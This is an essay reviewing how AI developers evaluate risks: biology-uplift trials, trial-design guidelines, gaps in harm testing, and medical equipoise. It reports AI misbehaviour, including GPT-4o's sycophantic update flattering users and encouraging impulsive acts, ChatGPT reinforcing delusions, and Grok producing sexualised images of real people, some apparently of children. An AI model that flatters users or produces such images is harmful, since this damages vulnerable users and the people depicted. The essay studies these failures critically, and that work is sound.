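This happened repeatedly in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities. The researchers gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, to work either with AI or without it throughout. Everyone could use the internet, and those with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025.

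Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4-fold, which is still a large effect. But much of the result depends on only ten people from non-scientific fields, who did all the written and multiple-choice tests, six of the eight sets. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models, which an ordinary novice would not have.

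On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5% and experts 22%. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that a novice with AI would beat an expert with AI. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%, which makes *S* about 0.5. A developer that tested only the model would have reported nearly twice the score that these users achieved with AI.

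AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hard part, which was finding the paper. An error in the instructions also affected those tasks, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, giving the control group one good document can remove most of the uplift on a task.

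### From a quiz to a laboratory

A quiz measures knowledge, a proxy task measures a skill related to the harmful one, and a whole task measures whether someone can complete the harmful task from start to finish. OpenAI runs automated proxy tests on every model its framework covers. Its Safety Advisory Group can also request "deep dives", which may include laboratory studies, when it wants more evidence. Relying on automated tests for routine checks is practical because OpenAI releases models faster than anyone can run long trials. But people who do much better on a quiz with AI can still fail in a laboratory.

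Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public whole-task trial between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. In four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted practical tasks that stood in for work someone could misuse. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

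The primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which suggests slightly worse results with AI, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

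Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were much harder than they expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The low success rates therefore look like a miscalculation rather than an attempt to make AI appear harmless.

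The trial's results look different with other endpoints. On one core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, this difference was significant. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without.

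A company that wanted to reassure the public could quote the primary outcome, while a critic could quote the 22 steps. The steps matter because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But the researchers had committed in advance to the primary outcome, so it is the safer guide to what this trial established. The trial did little to rule out a large effect, since the upper end of its interval, 2.62, would have failed the FDA's limit of 1.8 for new diabetes drugs.

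Many of the same models were available in this trial and in Zhang and colleagues' study, yet the results differ greatly. The difference in endpoints probably explains much of the gap, though the participants and tasks also differed. Text is a poor way to teach manual skills, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Both studies are now out of date as measures of risk because they tested models about a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

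Nobody can ethically test the real harmful task, so even a complete laboratory task is a proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers show a proxy predicts performance on related tasks before relying on it. They suggest, as an example of a sufficient standard, that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. This would be better than assuming that any biology quiz is an adequate proxy, but a proxy that barely met the standard would leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

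What an evaluation measures can also change which model looks most dangerous. *FUSE* scored 12 commercial models on what they knew, how well they resisted attempts to misuse them, and how usable their harmful answers were. These scores were only weakly to moderately correlated. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and models that resisted misuse well did not give less usable answers when they did comply. A regulator who ranked the models by knowledge would get a different order from one who ranked them by resistance.

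### How hard testers try

Researchers control the dose in a drug trial, and the equivalent in an AI evaluation is how much effort and skill testers put into drawing out an ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that participants may not realise they can upload photographs of their experiments to get help. In Hong and colleagues' trial, everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups, but 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image. Most people interviewed for the standard thought that participants in safety studies should have some training or already know the tools.

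Hong and colleagues had enough data to check only one laboratory task, and on that task neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images predicted success. Perhaps the participants lacked the knowledge to ask good questions or recognise wrong answers, in which case a short course in prompting would not have changed much. A determined criminal, though, might have months to learn, or might work with someone who already has the knowledge.

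OpenAI tries to approximate what such a person could achieve by testing with the most capable settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. In its newer framework, OpenAI adds that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. These rules again favour caution over the company's convenience.

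Effort spent on a test is useful only if it helps distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with a testing method that would get a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the method fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If the dangerous model gave a harmful answer to one question in 1,000 on a fixed list, and the safe one to one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence. But if the method succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure wouldn't change the odds, even though the high success rate could make the test look demanding.

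In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it, but the finding suggests that tests with safeguards on would not always be much more reassuring than tests with them off.

### Deciding how much uplift is too much

In the invented example, someone still has to decide whether a threefold increase is dangerous. OpenAI uses the word "meaningful" and Anthropic uses "significantly". OpenAI sets scores in advance on its automated tests to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also depends on how good the tests were. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its most precise threshold, for AI research, depends partly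 on whether the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automation as a plausible major cause.

There is good reason to rely on judgment, because a fixed threshold on a flawed test could force a company to restrict a harmless model or allow it to release a dangerous one. But judgment also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company was wrong. If a developer had declared before the trial that anything above a twofold increase would count as meaningful, a threefold increase would be harder to dispute.

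A numerical threshold would have its own problems, because it depends on the comparator. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest uplift that a study should be designed to detect. If 25% of people already succeed with rival models and 10% with older tools, a new model that enabled everyone to succeed would provide a fourfold uplift over the rival models and a tenfold uplift over the older tools. A developer could therefore make a fivefold threshold impossible to cross by choosing the stronger baseline.

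Very low baselines cause the opposite problem. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. That makes sense if the task was impossible without AI. But if 5% of people could do it unaided, a control group of ten would contain no successes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so a study that small could easily produce the most serious warning by chance. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

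### What the 2026 trial guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for studies that randomly give some people access to AI and compare them with others. Several would limit a developer's freedom to choose a convenient answer after seeing the data.

Researchers should register the study before it starts, publish the protocol and analysis plan, and report any departures from them. They should name a single primary outcome in advance, or a combination with a justified weighting. If they have to change it later, they should report both versions. They should justify the control condition and decide beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice. These two steps cover much of the choice of comparator and threshold.

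Hong and colleagues' trial, which ran before these guidelines appeared, meets much of this standard. The researchers registered the trial before participants began work and named one primary outcome. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started and lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial had ended, but they did both before they knew which participants had used AI. They also reported the lower pass mark, so readers can judge whether it matters.

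Under the guidelines, researchers may accept support from AI companies, but they should disclose all money and in-kind help, including free access to models, and flag any support from a company whose product they are testing. They should also state who had authority over the design, the analysis and the decision to publish. This matters because a company can influence a study without paying for it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a study funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with model access and technical help from OpenAI.

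Hong and colleagues name the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the biosecurity grantmaker Sentinel Bio as funders. Each had one representative on an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The advisory board also authorised publication. There is good reason for a security check on research like this, and nothing suggests that the funders tried to suppress the result. But an industry representative sat on a body that could have blocked publication, and a disclosure that covered only money and design would have left this out.

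The guidelines' treatment of statistical significance is the part least suited to danger testing. For new claims about the effects of AI, they recommend a *p*-value below 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, to prevent false alarms from setting bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should instead put more weight on avoiding missed dangers, because missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. They would keep the usual cutoff and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance. With the stricter cutoff and the same kind of test, they would have needed roughly 130. A team that adopted the stricter cutoff without recruiting more people would be more likely to miss a dangerous effect.

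Vaccaro and colleagues' approach seems better for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. They also recommend that anyone claiming a model is safe should show that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance, which is close to what the FDA required of diabetes drugs. The 2026 guidelines also allow this kind of test and require studies to report effect sizes and confidence intervals. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines produces better studies, and their writers recommend expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to guide policy.

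## Whether developer-chosen evaluations miss harms

Every set of tests leaves something out, so an untested harm does not by itself show that developers choose badly. Showing that they systematically miss harms would require evidence that the missing harms matter to the people exposed to them, that developers omit these harms more often than chance or technical difficulty can explain, and that the omissions suit the developers. If nobody knows how to measure a harm, for example, its absence from the tests is not evidence that developers left it out for their own benefit.

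The ideal evidence would be a long list of harms that records how much damage each one does, how hard it is to test for, and which developers test for it before release. The available evidence is less direct. Studies count what reports, papers and benchmarks cover, and a few well-documented failures show what companies knew beforehand.

### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored each report and source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result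 with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison shows that outsiders do detailed work on these harms, but it probably exaggerates how much worse developers do, because the researchers found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects. A paper found by searching for bias tests will nearly always contain one, whereas a release report has to cover everything about a model.

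The profit motive alone doesn't explain the low scores. In reports released with models, non-profit developers averaged 0.56, the same as companies, and government developers averaged 0.36. One interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources.

Environmental costs are better evidence for the charge, because developers had already shown that they could report them. The 5 models released in the second quarter of 2022 averaged 2.0 for reporting these costs, and the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. These samples are small, but Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting had declined within individual companies. One of the ten people they interviewed said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business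 metrics or satisfy a regulator, and that the company downplayed bias because of the political climate.

The record on bias is more mixed, with the average score falling to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 but returning to 1.09 a year later. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations.

Reuel and colleagues measured what developers reported, so a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would score zero. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies like AISI and METR, because those covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Their study therefore can't show whether developers spend too much effort on catastrophic risks, but the interviews suggest that commercial and political considerations influence which ordinary harms developers examine.

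### What companies and universities study

If commercial incentives distort the choice of questions, university researchers can be expected to choose different questions from company researchers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, and found them in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

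The difference varies a lot by topic. Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The rates below are their counts divided by each group's total number of generative AI papers.

| Topic | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
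| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictive features and similar behaviour | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |

Companies wrote about misinformation roughly a third as often as universities did, and twice as often about accuracy, which customers want. This fits the charge that developers' choices miss some harms. But the two groups hardly differed on persuasion, flattery and addictive features, which a company might have a strong commercial reason not to discuss. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

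Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots. Their search terms included "addictive" but could have missed a paper about "emotional reliance", the term OpenAI uses. Even so, university researchers don't seem to have filled the gap.

Universities are also an imperfect comparison group. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. If companies influence what academics study, comparing the two groups will understate that influence.

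Academic researchers also favour some subjects over others. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers, using a database search that ended in August 2023. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and nearly half concerned fairness alone. Most of the rest concerned seven other principles, including dignity and autonomy. Researchers had therefore built few tools to measure the harm a fake nude does to someone's dignity, or the loss of autonomy that can come from heavy dependence on a chatbot, even though many researchers had no model to sell.

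Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for predefined, known risks. Only 72 listed the risks they left out. Just five covered well-documented problems that safety testers usually overlook, such as unequal harm to vulnerable people. Many people need protection from known risks, so the 81% figure is less alarming than it sounds. A better search for unknown risks would not help these people if developers left the known ones untested.

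The same review suggests a simple way to estimate how often a failure would occur in use. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the review's inputs give:

- self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011
- sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090

These are about 11 and 9,000 failures per million queries. (The review gives a much lower result for sexual content, but that doesn't match its own inputs.) Refusal rates of 98% and 85% therefore hide a roughly 800-fold difference in how often failures occur. Frequency is only part of harm, since one bad answer about suicide can be fatal, while much sexual content hurts nobody. But only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, so developers can't use most of them to learn which failures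 matter most.

### Public benchmarks and loss of control

Public benchmarks have also neglected some harms that developers test for. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Code of Practice. In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the Code concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

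This result is unsurprising because Prandi and colleagues chose only six benchmarks. One of them, a general knowledge test called MMLU, supplied 59% of the questions, and the others covered subjects such as common sense and social bias. Their survey of company reports lists a set of biosecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but they did not include that set in the analysis. More suitable public tests now exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 19 safety benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including loss of control, and runs 1,188 of their items on 18 models.

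Still, developers took loss of control seriously, while some of the most widely used public tests omitted it. Everyone is exposed to that harm, and a bad result could delay a company's product. Developers' attention to it is therefore evidence against the simple theory that they avoid every inconvenient question.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. The updated model could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

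OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. OpenAI had changed several parts of the model's training, and one change rewarded it for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests, and a trial with a small number of users gave mostly positive results. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while those for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress.

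OpenAI had good reason to expect the problem. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users in the trial liked it.

Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the lack of a test for flattery, since OpenAI was already adding one to its release process on 2 May. Users' approval had served as a proxy for their welfare, and flattery raises approval without improving welfare. The mistake also benefited OpenAI commercially, at least in the short term, because people tend to keep using a product they like.

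However, OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, published an unflattering account of what happened, and promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch. A better dangerous capability evaluation would probably not have prevented this. The update made GPT-4o more agreeable but not noticeably more capable, so no capability threshold would have applied.

### Vulnerable chatbot users

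The update made an older problem worse. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, cites press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had been reinforcing for some time. Strauss and colleagues, writing in May 2025, mention related harms in lawsuits against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The suits alleged that its addictive design had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with the bots.

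When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had research projects on emotional reliance but had not made them part of its release process. The model launched without a standard test for emotional reliance or for conversations with users who showed signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, introduced both tests and applied them to the August model.

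| Test | August model | October model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of psychosis, mania or delusions (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, user's intent (existing) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 0.805 | 0.890 |

A score of 1 would mean that the model never gave an answer OpenAI's policies forbid. The August model scored much lower on the new tests than on the existing ones, but a low first score was almost guaranteed because OpenAI had built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly. Even so, the scores show that the August model had serious weaknesses that OpenAI could greatly reduce within two months. OpenAI had released the model without these measurements.

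Suicide is a partial exception to the charge, since OpenAI had tested for it for longer. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed how they handle long conversations as an area to improve. People who rely on a chatbot for company are especially likely to have long conversations with it.

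OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. If 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, the first group has about 350,000 people and the other two have about 750,000 each. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their distress, and it may have helped some of them. But anyone deciding which harms matter to users would have had good reason to consider these groups.

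OpenAI points out that rare events are difficult to measure. Suppose that 0.15% of users have suicidal conversations, and that a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged users who really are in danger is

(0.0015 × 0.99) / (0.0015 × 0.99 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 13%

So even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. This makes it hard to count cases in live use, but a company can still write difficult conversations and check how a model responds. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 conversations for each of the three areas and help from more than 170 clinicians, and it could have started earlier.

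Since October 2025, OpenAI's baseline tests for new models have covered emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI later also tested GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations in which a user might harm someone else.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. That figure came from separate estimates by The New York Times and the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate.

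The centre also made a wider estimate that included men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made. SpaceDaily reports that the centre estimated 23,000 of these appeared to show children. That corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so the sampling error is around 20% either way, and classification mistakes could add further error. Even if the true number were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have made 2,300 such images in under two weeks.

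The harm from Grok's new image-editing feature was easy to foresee, because the feature edited photographs of real people in response to short requests such as "remove her clothes". X had also written about child sexual abuse material in the risk reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, one report called it a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk. None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok.

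xAI's own safety policy did not clearly exclude the harm. In August 2025, xAI (2025) divided AI risk into malicious use and loss of control. A new version, which xAI (2025) dated 31 December, kept these headings while the images were spreading. Undressing a stranger is malicious use on any ordinary reading, but a broad heading does not ensure that anyone runs a particular test. In June 2026, xAI (2026) described a particular focus on malicious use and on ways around safeguards. Testing for clever ways around safeguards would not be enough if a plain request worked.

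Outsiders have had trouble finding out what xAI tested, and when. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had released Grok 4 and earlier versions without publicly disclosing any safety testing. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's features and submitted a required report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The outcome was still undecided in early December.

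The difficulty of testing is not much of an excuse here either. OpenAI's October 2025 tests covered sexual exploitation and sexual content involving minors. They show that another developer treated sexual abuse as a routine subject for evaluation, although they did not test photo editing.

Vergnolle argues in an opinion article that Grok lacked safeguards because the company put speed, edginess and market value first. The staffing figures cited in the article are consistent with this accusation about motive. Internal documents reportedly showed a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. The case is strong evidence about xAI and X, but it doesn't show that other developers are equally careless.

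### What the cyber incidents of 2026 support

Developers can point to cyberattacks as a danger they were right to choose early. OpenAI says it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached their current capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved their scores on a set of hacking exercises from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and security companies because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

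The Hugging Face breach and Astra's Critical rating followed within months. According to CyberInsider, the breach happened during an evaluation. If developers had waited for such an incident before building cyber tests, they would have had far less time to prepare.

OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems against this danger. A company that chose only tests it expected to pass would have left cybersecurity out. Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that industry leaders issue such warnings to present themselves as the only people who can solve the risks. This could explain some of the public statements, but it is less convincing as a reason for holding back a company's largest training run.

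Being right about cyberattacks does not show that developers were right to leave out other harms. If there were ten serious harms and a developer tested for three, all three could prove real without providing any evidence about the other seven. Developers also disagreed about cyberattacks, since Anthropic does not include hacking among its named threat models. The Hugging Face breach showed that OpenAI had anticipated the type of harm but not fully how it would happen.

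The cases above also exaggerate the problem in one respect, because they attracted attention only after something had gone wrong. When a developer tests for a harm and prevents it, there is usually no scandal. Developers also test for more than the harms on their dangerous capability lists. OpenAI's October 2025 results cover 13 kinds of forbidden content, including threats, extremism and the exposure of personal data.

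For harms that develop over months, such as emotional dependence, monitoring after release is a reasonable substitute for earlier tests if someone acts on the results. Strauss and colleagues object that companies hold nearly all the relevant data and have good commercial reasons not to publish what it shows. Their objection is strongest for slow harms, because outsiders would need that data to notice them.

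### What surveys of concern could settle

Surveys of public concern could help identify which harms matter to people, but they are a poor way to hear from those most affected. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. A random survey of 1,000 users would include one or two of them on average, and none about 22% of the time (0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). A survey of Grok's users could leave out most of the women whose photographs those users altered. People may also worry about something unlikely and overlook a harm that is already affecting them.

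Surveys of experts have a different weakness. Hiscott argues that AI researchers have probably benefited from technology more than most people and may therefore pay too little attention to its risks. Hiscott cites a 2022 study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any negative potential. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a paper about a new algorithm may have little reason to discuss its social effects.

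A survey could show that the public, experts and developers rank harms differently, but not whose ranking is best. Showing that developers had missed an important harm would require evidence about how exposed people are to it and how severe it is.

### How far the evidence supports the charge

The charge is probably right in a narrow form. OpenAI and xAI released products without adequate checks for harms they could have foreseen and at least partly tested for. Each harm was closely tied to something that could attract users, such as agreeable answers, companionship or a permissive image editor. That connection is a plausible reason for the omissions, and the interviews by Reuel and colleagues support it. But the pattern does not always hold, because coding skill also attracts customers, and OpenAI tests carefully for the cyberattacks it makes possible.

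The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that developers consistently avoid questions with inconvenient answers. Developers took up loss of control and cyberattacks early, and academic researchers neglected some of the same harms that companies did. The evidence also doesn't show how often developers miss a harm, because a few publicly known failures aren't enough to calculate a rate.

It is also hard to say which developer misses the most harms. Two of the three cases involve OpenAI partly because it published its test results and explained its mistakes. xAI disclosed much less, so counting documented omissions would make the more open company look worse.

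## Equipoise and whose uncertainty makes a question worth testing

Testers can think of far more questions than they have time to answer, and even a complete record of the harms developers have missed would not show which tests to run next. Medical researchers have the same problem, and their trials may also give some patients the worse treatment. Their best-known response is equipoise, the requirement of real uncertainty about which treatment is better. They have argued for fifty years about whose uncertainty should count. The argument is relevant to AI because developers, outside experts and the people exposed to a harm are often unsure about different things.

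### Doctors, experts and patients

The idea of equipoise is older than the term. Joffe and Truog, in *Equipoise and Randomization*, quote Hill, who wrote in 1963 that a doctor could accept random assignment only if the choice of treatment seemed "a matter of indifference". Hill had helped design the earliest published randomised trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, but he had defended that trial as a fair way to ration a drug when there was too little for everyone.

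The law professor Charles Fried introduced the term "equipoise" in 1974. As the philosopher London (2020) explains in *Equipoise*, Fried thought that doctors owe complete loyalty to each patient's health. A doctor may therefore let chance decide the treatment only if neither option seems better after the doctor weighs the likely benefits and harms. If two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping but one would help more, the doctor has to prescribe that one.

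Hardly any trial could satisfy Fried's rule that the doctor must be perfectly undecided, because the early results that make a trial worth running usually give the doctor a preference too. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that the first pair of patients contributes as much to the statistical conclusion as the last, so a doctor bound by this rule should start worrying after the first pair, long before the results are nearly conclusive. London adds that the rule most easily permits a trial when good evidence already shows that two treatments are equally good, which is when doctors would learn least from the trial.

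Freedman proposed looking for uncertainty in the profession instead of in the individual doctor. Clinical equipoise exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the best treatment, even if each of them is confident. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment can still enrol patients if competent colleagues prefer the other.

Freedman also required that a successful trial be likely to settle the disagreement. This rules out "fastidious" trials, in which researchers control the conditions so tightly that the results are no use in ordinary practice. His requirement that experts disagree rules out trials of discredited remedies such as Laetrile, however much political pressure their supporters apply.

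In *Community Equipoise and the Architecture of Clinical Research*, Karlawish and Lantos (1997) argued that the relevant community includes patients as well as doctors. Under community equipoise, the two groups decide together whether to run a trial and what kind. They suggested that patients should help choose the endpoints and enrolment rules, take part in ethical review, and help evaluate the results while a trial is running.

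### Three verdicts on one trial

Freedman discusses a breast cancer trial that ended early because too few patients enrolled. The investigators blamed the low enrollment largely on their own lack of equipoise.

Suppose a similar trial randomly assigns women to mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, or to lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some surrounding tissue, followed by radiation. Suppose also that half of the surgeons recommend mastectomy because they believe it raises ten-year survival by two percentage points, while the rest recommend lumpectomy because they believe mastectomy makes no difference to survival.

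Fried's rule would stop the trial because every surgeon has a preference. Freedman would allow it if it were large enough to detect a difference of two points, because the profession is divided.

Karlawish and Lantos would also want to know what the women think. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* notes that many women may prefer lumpectomy because it is less disfiguring. Suppose most of them would accept mastectomy only if it improved survival by at least five points. Then neither of the results the surgeons consider plausible would change their choice. They could reasonably reject the trial, or ask for one that measured something they were unsure about, such as how often the cancer returns or what life is like after each operation. But if they would accept mastectomy for a gain of one point, the surgeons' trial would answer their question too.

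Even when only doctors count, it can be hard to decide who belongs to the community. Joffe and Truog describe a discussion at Boston Children's Hospital in 2004 about a proposed trial of blood transfusions for critically ill children. The trial would have compared two red blood cell levels as thresholds for transfusion. Doctors at the hospital mostly used the lower one, though no data supported their choice, and practice elsewhere varied. A few of the hospital's doctors argued that this wider disagreement obliged them to join the trial. Most thought it would be unethical to enrol patients unless the hospital's doctors were personally uncertain or at least disagreed with one another.

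### Objections and replies

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject equipoise altogether. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they argue that it wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research. A doctor treats a patient for that patient's benefit, whereas a researcher tries to learn something that will help others. According to Joffe and Truog, Miller and Brody would instead ask whether the question is worth answering and the methods can answer it, whether the benefits to participants and society justify the risks, and whether participants have given valid consent. In *Clinical equipoise and the incoherence of research ethics*, Miller and Brody grant that a trial should begin with an honest null hypothesis, the working assumption that the treatments do not differ. But they say that equipoise confuses this sound rule of method with a questionable ethical one.

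Ordinary trials provide some support for their view. Many include an extra scan or biopsy purely for research, though no expert thinks an unnecessary biopsy is good for the patient. London observes that if doctors could never act against a patient's medical interests, these procedures would be forbidden too.

Paul Miller and Charles Weijer defended equipoise in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), treating Fried's and Freedman's versions as complementary. They argue that disagreement among experts justifies starting a trial, and that each doctor must then decide whether it suits a particular patient. The doctor may offer the trial unless evidence that ought to convince colleagues suggests that doing so would be medically irresponsible. Research-only procedures must meet a separate standard, which weighs their risks against the value of the knowledge gained.

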